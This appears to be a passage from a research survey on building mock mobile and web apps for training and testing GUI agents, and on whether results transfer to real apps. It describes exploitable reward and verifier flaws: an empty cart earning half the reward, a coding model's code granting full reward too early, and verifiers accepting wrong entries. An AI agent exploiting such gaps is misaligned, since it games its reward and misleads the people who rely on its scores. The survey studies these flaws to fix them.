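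**A recorded attempt** also shows what happened after each action. *GUI-GENESIS* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) records a GUI agent attempting tasks in WeChat mini-apps, which are small programs that run inside WeChat, and turns each recording into a separate app for that one task. Even a failed attempt shows the design and some of the order of the pages. The coding model invents whatever the recording doesn't show, and its instructions require three to five plausible wrong options in every list the agent chooses from.

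*Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds working apps from 1,570 recordings of people completing tasks in 50 apps. The system merges all the recordings of an app into one description of its behavior before any model writes code. For example, the home page shows Xi'an in one recording and Beijing in another. A model that saw the recordings separately might build two pages, but comparing them suggests one page with a city setting. When the same button has different effects in two recordings, the system looks for a recorded condition that explains the difference. If it finds none, it leaves the behavior out of the working app.

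*Screen2Bench* (Maheshwari, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) uses video alone to build mock versions of software that researchers can't access. The paper gives the example of hospital record systems, which three companies supply to more than 80% of US non-federal acute care hospitals. Public tutorials may show how such software works. A program picks out the frames where the screen changes, groups them by type of screen and extracts their text so that the coding model can copy the wording exactly. The model infers behavior from the changes between frames, so functions that nobody recorded may be missing or wrong.

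*AutoWebWorld* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives a model only a theme and the name of a familiar site. The model writes a finite state machine, which lists the states a website can be in and the actions that lead from one to another. A state consists of the current page and variables such as the chosen size or the contents of the cart. Each action has a precondition and an effect. For example, "Add to cart" might require a size and a color, and it puts the item in the cart. A second model turns the specification into a website. A search program then finds the shortest routes to the goal states, and each route becomes the solution to a task. The website's logic is fully known and doesn't have to be inferred, because a model made it up, but the real site may work differently.

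The methods also differ in scale and cost:

| Method | Starting material | Applications built | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleWoB | Description, optional screenshots | 63 in the released benchmark | Not given |
| VeriEnv | Screenshots | 149 | $3.60 and 83.5 minutes each |
| GUI-Genesis | One agent's attempt | 1,118, each for one task | About $0.27 each |
| Trace2World | Many human recordings | 50 | About 3.6 hours and 1,160 model calls each |
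| Screen2Bench | Video | Copies of 3 healthcare apps | Not given |
| AutoWebWorld | Theme and site name | 29 | About $3.77 each for design and code |

These costs are small compared with the days of work that went into a typical *MobileGym* app, but they exclude the effort of collecting the recordings. For Trace2World, people performed 1,570 tasks to produce them.

### Mistakes that the app and verifier share

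Many faults in generated apps are easy to find because something visibly breaks. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, examined 500 unrepaired websites generated by a language model and found an average of 12.4 defects per site. These included broken links, facts that differed from page to page, and tasks that needed a button the site didn't have. Only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible. Automatic checks and repairs raised that to 94.8%.

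When a mock app and its verifier share a mistake, no error reveals it. Wang and colleagues found an example in Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services app. In the real app, tapping "Disable quick pay" opens a confirmation and leaves the setting on. In a mock version they built with a method modeled on PhoneWorld, another project that generates phone apps, the first tap turned quick pay off. A verifier that read the final setting would pass an agent after that tap, even though quick pay would still be on in the real app.

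The apartment site from Chae and colleagues could go wrong in a similar way. One task is to sort the listings in Columbus, Ohio, from the lowest price and report the first one. The verifier gets its answer by running the same search through the mock site's API. If the site sorted prices as text, "$1,050" would come before "$900", and if the page and the API shared that code, both would put the $1,050 apartment first. An agent that copied the first listing would pass, while one that looked for the lowest price and reported the $900 apartment would fail.

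A model can also simplify the app and the reward together. In one example from Cao and colleagues, the task is to check tomorrow's weather in the city of Lvliang. The plan for the app gave partial rewards for finding the city and opening its page, and a full reward once tomorrow's forecast was visible. In the generated code, opening the city's page earns the full reward immediately because, according to a comment in the code, the page will show tomorrow's weather anyway. The reward matches the app, but the agent never has to choose a day. In a real weather app that opens on today's forecast, it might stop too early.

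### Replaying a known solution

The most common safeguard is to run a sequence of actions that should complete the task and check that the verifier passes it. In GUI-Genesis, the coding model first reviews its own program, then writes a script that follows the ideal route. If the test fails, the model starts again, up to five times. Of the 1,118 apps, 82.65% passed. Cao and colleagues still used the last version of the other 194 or so in their experiments, so that the task set would match the one they used on real apps.

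A successful replay shows that a task can be completed. It reveals little about wrong attempts, as another of their examples illustrates. The task is to order a beef burger without onions, and with equal weights the reward is:

reward = 0.5 × (cart has a burger) + 0.5 × (cart has no onion)

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The correct order scores 1, and a burger with onions scores 0.5. An empty cart also scores 0.5 because it contains no onion, so an agent could get half the reward by doing nothing. Replaying the correct order would never reveal this flaw, but a single test with an empty cart would. Cao and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration, and they tell the coding model not to reward an agent for opening the app, but the mistake is still easy to make.

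In AutoWebWorld, a program replays every route on the generated website and discards any that runs into a missing or broken element. This left 11,663 recorded solutions at a cost of about $0.04 each. The replay checks the website against the state machine, so it can't detect a wrong rule in the state machine itself. It also doesn't test the instructions, which a language model wrote afterward from the routes.

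In a sample of 25 AutoWebWorld tasks, one agent completed five and another completed four. Wu and colleagues conclude that the sites are not trivially easy compared with real ones. Unclear instructions could also explain some of the failures, and a human score on the same 25 tasks would have helped show whether they did.

Chae and colleagues had four graduate students check 30 tasks and their verifiers. The students judged 90% of the tasks possible to complete, but only 76% of the verifiers correct. The main cause of the verifier errors was the reset, which sometimes filled the database with different random data, so the stored answer no longer matched the site. Rerunning the verifier's search fixes an outdated answer, but it would not fix the apartment site's sorting error, because the search would return the same wrong listing.

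### Replaying what people did in the real app

A replay is much stronger evidence when the solution comes from the real product. Trace2World repeats every recorded task in the mock app, and a separate checker compares the result with the original recording, including what happened along the way. The checker has no access to the generated verifier or to the description that the app is based on, so it doesn't inherit their assumptions. It would reject the mock Meituan because the confirmation never appeared.

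The repair agent can then change the app's code, but not the agreed description of how the app behaves. If three rounds of repair aren't enough, the system drops the task.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 200 recorded tasks from ten apps. A task counted as faithful only if the mock app matched the recording on six points, including the data, the effects of actions and the final state.

| Method | Reached the end of the task | Matched on all six points |
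|---|---|---|
| Trace2World | 98.0% | 91.1% |
| Trace2World, checked without the recordings | 98.5% | 79.1% |
| Their version of GUI-Genesis | 94.8% | 59.8% |
| Their version of PhoneWorld | 57.0% | 22.4% |

The first two rows are the most informative because they differ only in the evidence used for checking. Without the recordings, the apps were just as easy to navigate to the end, but the share of tasks that matched the original was 12 percentage points lower. A test of whether an agent can reach the last page would have missed this difference.

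The other two rows need more caution because Wang and colleagues built the competing versions themselves, and GUI-Genesis was designed to produce an app for one task rather than a faithful copy. A model scored all the comparisons, although people agreed with 90.2% of its verdicts in a sample of 1,200.

### Deliberate wrong attempts

Screen2Bench adds wrong attempts that the verifier should reject, such as doing nothing, skipping a step, entering a wrong value or reversing a decision. It also divides the work among several agents. A builder writes the screens, and a critic compares them with the original video. Another agent writes the tasks, and a second critic looks for gaps in the checks and for instructions that give away the answer. A validator then replays the correct solution and tests the verifier with the wrong attempts.

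The critics review work that other agents produced, which should make them more likely to find faults in it. But all the agents in a build run on the same base model, so they could still misread a screen in the same way.

One of the generated tasks concerns a patient's power wheelchair. The agent has to find out which documents the order requires, fax them to the right supplier and record this in a signed note. Consider a simplified version with invented details, in which the correct solution enters four values. The validator changes one value at a time and leaves the other three correct:

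| Value | Correct entry | Altered entry | Verdict on the altered attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Northside Medical | Lakeside Medical | Fail |
| Fax number | 1-800-555-0199 | 1-800-555-0198 | Pass |
| Equipment | Power wheelchair | Walker | Fail |
| Priority | Urgent | Routine | Fail |

The verifier has no check on the fax number, so it passes an attempt that sent a patient's records to a stranger. Maheshwari and colleagues measure this kind of gap with what they call check strength:

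check strength = entered values whose alteration makes a check fail ÷ all stored values entered in the correct solution

Here it is three out of four, or 75%. Adding a line that compares the stored number with 1-800-555-0199 raises it to 100%. The idea comes from mutation testing, in which programmers plant small errors in a program to see whether its tests detect them.

In a separate test, the verifier for the actual wheelchair task rejected all 27 wrong attempts, including one with the wrong fax number. Claude Code, the coding agent that Screen2Bench runs on, also wrote a task for the same recorded work without the extra safeguards. That task's verifier accepted 8 of 23 wrong attempts. It had no coded check on the note, so an agent could skip the note and still pass every coded check.

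Check strength can miss an error that the app, the solution and the verifier share. If the model misreads the fax number in the video as 1-800-555-0189 and uses it in all three, altering that number still makes the check fail, so check strength is 100% even though the expected value is wrong. Comparing the app with the video is more likely to reveal the error. Check strength also does not cover free text, which a model judge grades, or changes that the solution never makes, such as sending a second fax.

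### How much the safeguards helped

Maheshwari and colleagues compared Screen2Bench with Claude Code alone, giving both the same videos, request, and limits on time and resources. Each method built every app twice with each of three models. A separate program, which neither method could access, then tested the tasks. To count as working, a task had to start unsolved, accept the correct solution and reasonable variations, reject a range of wrong attempts, and make available every value the agent needed.

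| Model | Working tasks, Screen2Bench | Working tasks, Claude Code alone | Check strength, Screen2Bench | Check strength, Claude Code alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 of 40 | 6 of 46 | 100% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 37 | 6 of 29 | 100% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 24 of 24 | 7 of 24 | 100% | 84% |

The counts of working tasks are better evidence than check strength. Screen2Bench requires its verifiers to check every stored value, so a check strength of 100% mostly confirms that the verifiers met this requirement. For Claude Code alone, check strength overstates the tasks' quality. With Sonnet, 90% of the entered values had an effective check, but most of the tasks failed because the supposed solution didn't work.

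With Opus, 32 of Claude Code's 40 failed tasks had coded checks that accepted at least one wrong attempt. A capable model can evidently write a convincing app and still omit a check on what the agent typed. The safeguards made a large difference here, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the critics from that of the wrong attempts.

All three apps were already mock applications, taken from HealthAdminBench. Real hospital software would have more screens and more behavior that a short video doesn't show. Every Screen2Bench build also stopped before confirming all of its own completion criteria, so the process doesn't yet finish reliably within the limits of the experiment.

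### Copyright, trademarks and service terms

A generated replica may copy a company's layout, colors, icons and wording. The requirements document for the mock iQIYI gives the exact shade of the company's brand green. One GUI-Genesis app reproduced a service agreement from the recording. In their discussion of ScaleWoB's broader effects, Liu and colleagues cover privacy and misuse but not copyright or trademarks.

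Two of the other papers address the legal side. Maheshwari and colleagues say that anyone reconstructing software should have appropriate authorization and comply with its license and with copyright. They avoided the problem in their own experiments by copying simulated apps with synthetic patient data. They also warn that recordings of real hospital software could expose patient information, since Claude Code sends video frames to the company that provides the model.

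Wang and colleagues copied real commercial apps and plan to release the results. They say they review recordings, images and finished apps for service terms, redistribution rights and trade dress (a product's distinctive look). They withhold anything that fails. They use the apps' names only to identify what they studied, without suggesting that the companies endorse the work. *OSWorld 2.0* took the more cautious approach of renaming its sites.

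These precautions were the researchers' own choice and don't establish that the replicas are lawful. A lab that used a mock app only for its own tests would avoid the question of redistribution, but it might still have to consider the terms of service that applied when someone recorded the original.

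## Whether results in mock applications hold for real ones

Researchers use mock applications to find out which agent is best, how often an agent would succeed for real users, and whether training an agent in a mock application improves its performance in the real one. Evidence on one of these questions doesn't settle the others.

Suppose two agents complete 60% and 40% of the tasks in a mock app, but only 40% and 20% in the real one. The mock results rank the agents correctly but overstate both success rates. Or suppose the success rates match, but the mock app leaves out a confirmation page. Training in the mock app could then teach an agent to stop one tap too early in the real one, lowering its real score even as its mock score rises.

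### What each claim needs

To show that a ranking of agents in mock applications holds in real ones, researchers have to test several agents in both, including some of similar ability, on enough tasks to tell them apart.

Researchers comparing success rates in mock and real applications should use the same tasks and starting points in both. They should also compare the results task by task, because an agent that completes 50 of 100 tasks in each setting might not be completing the same 50.

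For training gains, they need to test an agent in both settings before and after training. The usual measure is:

share of gain retained = gain in real apps ÷ gain in mock apps

The retained share doesn't measure the size of the gain. If training raised an agent's success rate from 10% to 12% in both mock and real applications, the share would be 100%.

### MobileGym's test on a real phone

The strongest single result comes from *MobileGym*, the hand-built mock phone. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, entirely in simulation and then tested it on a Redmi phone with real apps. On 59 tasks, the results were:

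```
simulation:  76.7% − 33.9% = 42.8 points
real phone:  72.9% − 32.2% = 40.7 points
retained:    40.7 ÷ 42.8   = 95.1%
```

The success rates in the two settings were also close, differing by 1.7 points before training and 3.8 points after it.

The researchers chose the 59 tasks partly by their results in simulation, so they are not a random sample. Each version of the model ran all 256 test tasks four times in simulation. The researchers dropped 189 tasks that neither version passed more than once, because these showed no simulated gain to look for on the phone. That left 67 tasks: 26 with a clear improvement, 21 that both versions usually passed, and 20 with mixed results. The researchers then removed eight that they couldn't safely or faithfully repeat on a phone, which left 59.

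The 42.8-point gain is therefore far from typical of the benchmark. Across all 256 tasks, training raised the simulated success rate by 12.8 points, from 9.4% to 22.2%. But choosing tasks this way probably didn't inflate the share of the gain that carried over to the phone, because some tasks will have qualified through luck in simulation that would not recur there.

The researchers also randomly picked 15 of the 189 excluded tasks as controls. Both versions failed all 15 on the phone, which is some evidence that the model wasn't failing tasks in the simulator that it could do in real apps. But 0 out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 18%, or 34 of the 189 tasks.

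Each version attempted each task only once on the phone, so the 95.1% figure is less precise than it looks. One more success for the trained model would have raised it to 99%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 91%. Treating the two sets of phone results as independent samples gives a rough 95% interval of 24 to 57 points for the gain, or 57% to 133% of the simulated gain. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because both versions attempted the same tasks. The model clearly improved on the phone, but the results are consistent with both almost complete transfer and the loss of a quarter of the gain.

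The answer format also differed: the model had to type answers into a form in simulation but could reply in its own words on the phone. On 12 question tasks where training clearly improved the simulated score, the untrained model scored 2.1% in simulation and 25.0% on the phone, while the trained model scored 79.2% in simulation and 83.3% on the phone. Part of the simulated gain on these tasks may therefore have come from learning to use the form, which would not help most users.

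In one attempt, a more useful skill carried over. A real Reddit community required a label, called a flair, on every post, a requirement the model had not encountered in training. The untrained model kept tapping the grayed-out "Post" button until it ran out of steps. The trained model tapped it twice, then responded to an asterisk beside the flair option by adding a label, and published the post.

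All these results come from one model and one training run of only ten updates. A longer run would give a model more opportunity to learn habits that work only in the simulator.

### ScaleWoB's ranking of five agents

Liu and colleagues tested whether agent rankings, rather than the benefits of training, carry over to real apps. They took the five agents they had tested on their benchmark of generated apps, ran them on 20 tasks in 17 real apps, including Instagram, Booking and eBay, and assessed the results by hand. They report that the agents ranked in the same order as on the benchmark.

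Three of the five agents used large commercial models, while the other two ran on models with about 8 billion parameters, so hardly anyone would expect two tests to rank them in unrelated orders. If the larger models were bound to finish ahead, only 12 orders would be possible, and the two tests would agree completely by chance 8.3% of the time. For unrelated tests, with all 120 orders possible, the figure would be 0.8%.

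Mock and real apps are also likely to rank agents in the same order when the agents' success rates are far apart. On the benchmark, Seed-1.8 scored 42.50%, Gemini 3 Pro scored 38.75% and GUI-Owl-1.5 scored 9.17%. If each agent's true success rate in real apps equaled its benchmark score, Seed-1.8 would finish ahead of GUI-Owl-1.5 in about 99% of 20-task tests, but ahead of Gemini 3 Pro in only slightly more than half.

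The order of those two leaders wasn't stable even on the benchmark. Each score is an average of two runs, and the published spread implies that Seed-1.8 completed 57 of the 120 tasks in one run and 45 in the other. Gemini 3 Pro completed 46 and 47. So it was partly luck that the two finished in the same order on the real-app test.

The comparison still has some value, because *AndroidWorld* scores would have given a different order. GUI-Owl-1.5 has the highest published *AndroidWorld* score of the five, at 71.6%, but it came last on both the generated apps and the real ones. This suggests that the generated apps test something that *AndroidWorld* does not. ScaleWoB's ranking is reasonable to trust for large differences, but not for scores a few points apart.

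An identical order doesn't show that the success rates match. Liu and colleagues also leave the question of training gains to future work.

### Paired tests in generated apps

Two of the projects that generate mock apps from recordings have measured training gains in both settings:

| Training environment | Tasks | Gain in mock apps | Gain in real apps | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace2World, first training stage | 100 | 16.7 points | 15.7 points | 94.0% |
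| Trace2World, apps checked without the recordings | 100 | 17.7 points | 9.7 points | 54.7% |
| Trace2World, final agent | 100 | 18.7 points | 16.3 points | 87.5% |
| GUI-Genesis | 149 | 10.1 points | 5.4 points | 53% |

Wang and colleagues designed the Trace2World test more carefully than MobileGym's in two ways. They fixed the list of tasks before seeing any results, and they repeated the training three times. The tasks covered 20 apps, and the agent had practiced on mock versions of all of them.

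The second row is the most important negative result. Wang and colleagues trained an agent in the same way and on the same tasks, but in apps that the builder had checked against its own understanding instead of the original recordings. Compared with the first row, the agent's gain was slightly larger in simulation but six points smaller on real phones, so anyone who looked only at the simulated scores would have chosen the worse training environment.

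The difference came mainly from tasks that the agent passed in the mock app but failed on the phone. These made up 18.3% of the total, compared with 10.0% when the builder used the recordings. This is to be expected from an app like the mock Meituan described earlier, where a single tap turned off quick pay.

Even with the better apps, the final agent completed more of the tasks in simulation (65.0%) than on phones (58.7%). That average gap of about six points is small enough for many purposes, but the two settings gave different results for 15% of individual tasks.

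Further training also helped little on this test. Between the first stage and the final agent, success on Trace2World's own benchmark rose by 12.4 points, but the gain on real phones grew by only 0.6 points. Simulated success on the same 100 tasks rose by only 2.0 points, so the small increase on real phones probably has more to do with the choice of tasks than with a failure to transfer. On a separate set of 235 *AndroidDaily* tasks, the success rate rose from 51.9% after the first stage to 58.3% for the final agent.

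Cao and colleagues tested four versions of one agent on GUI-Genesis apps and on the real WeChat mini-apps. Converted to numbers of tasks, their results were:

| Version of the agent | Completed in mock apps | Completed in real mini-apps |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 58 of 149 | 55 of 149 |
| Trained in real mini-apps, scored by a model | 66 | 61 |
| Trained in mock apps, scored by a model | 71 | 62 |
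| Trained in mock apps, scored by code | 73 | 63 |

The order is the same in both columns, but in the real mini-apps each of the three trained versions is only one task apart from the next. Cao and colleagues report that training in mock apps with code-based rewards beat training in the real ones by 3.27%, a relative difference that amounts to two tasks.

Training in real mini-apps added eight successes in the mock apps and six in the real ones. Training in mock apps with code-based rewards added 15 in the mock apps but only eight in the real ones, so nearly half of that improvement did not carry over. With gains this small, luck could account for some of the difference.

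Cao and colleagues estimate that one round of training in real mini-apps, with 12,000 attempts, costs more than $28,000, mostly for renting phones. The mock apps cost about $300 to generate, and training in them gave a similar improvement.

### Combining mock and real practice

Developers can combine real and mock apps. *PhoneBuddy* (Tang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a small agent and, after the same initial training, compares reinforcement learning in real apps only with reinforcement learning in both real and mock apps. People scored the results on 150 tasks on real phones.

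The agent completed 55 tasks before reinforcement learning, 61 after practicing in real apps and 68 after practicing in both real and mock apps. Both training runs used the same number of updates, so the mock apps did not simply add more practice. *PhoneWorld* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes the mock apps and reports the same results, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

A difference of seven tasks is encouraging but could be partly chance. The reward method also differed, since a model judged attempts in real apps while code checked those in mock apps, so more accurate rewards might explain some of the benefit. The experiment also had no agent that practiced only in mock apps during reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues accordingly present mock apps as a supplement to real ones rather than a replacement.

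### What the mocks leave out

A realistic appearance does not ensure that results from a mock app hold for the real one. Feng and colleagues asked seven people to tell real apps from the simulated ones in AppSim-Bench. Shown matching screenshots, they were undecided 46.3% of the time. When they decided, they mistook the simulation for the real app in 19.0% of cases. With moving sequences, they were undecided less often and made fewer mistakes. This suggests that an agent's ability to recognize buttons should carry over to real apps, but it gives little evidence about what happens after the agent presses them.

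*PhoneWorld* checked behavior more directly by auditing four of its mock apps, weighting each page by how often people visited it in the real app. The mocks displayed pages accounting for 97.7% of visits, and an agent could navigate to pages accounting for 92.4%, but the pages' functions worked for only 73.0% of visits.

The effect on results depends on what is missing:

| Missing or simplified in the mock | Claim most at risk | Reason |
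|---|---|---|
| Pop-ups, advertisements and slow pages | Success rates | Real tasks take more steps and offer more chances to fail. |
| Feeds and search results that adapt to the user | Success rates | The right item may be harder to find, or may change between attempts. |
| Captchas, login checks and fraud checks | Success rates | They can stop an agent that would otherwise succeed. If they stop every agent equally, the ranking survives. |
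| Less common features and alternative routes | Ranking | An agent may lose points for trying a sensible route that works only in the real app. |
| Declined payments, sold-out items and server errors | Training gains | The agent learns that pressing the button is enough and gets no practice at recovering. |
| Confirmation steps and other rules that the builder got wrong | Training gains | The agent earns rewards for actions that fail in the real app. |
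| Redesigns after the mock was built | Training gains | The agent keeps practicing on an outdated layout. |

Some omissions affect more than one claim. Pop-ups would also change the ranking if one agent closed them reliably and another got stuck.

On tasks that involved operating an app without reporting an answer, *MobileGym*'s trained model averaged 12.2 steps when it succeeded on a real phone and 10.1 in simulation. Cao and colleagues also found that pop-ups and loading screens sometimes made real tasks longer. Feng and colleagues estimate that the pages and routes missing from their mock apps account for at most 4.28% of measured success, but that limit doesn't cover differences in how a company's servers behave.

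Results in mock applications are least certain to hold for real ones when tasks involve payments, deletions or other irreversible actions. *MobileGym* dropped such tasks from its real-phone test, and Wang and colleagues included only tasks whose starting state they could restore. There is therefore no real-phone result to compare with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 67.9% success rate on high-risk tasks in *MobileGym*.
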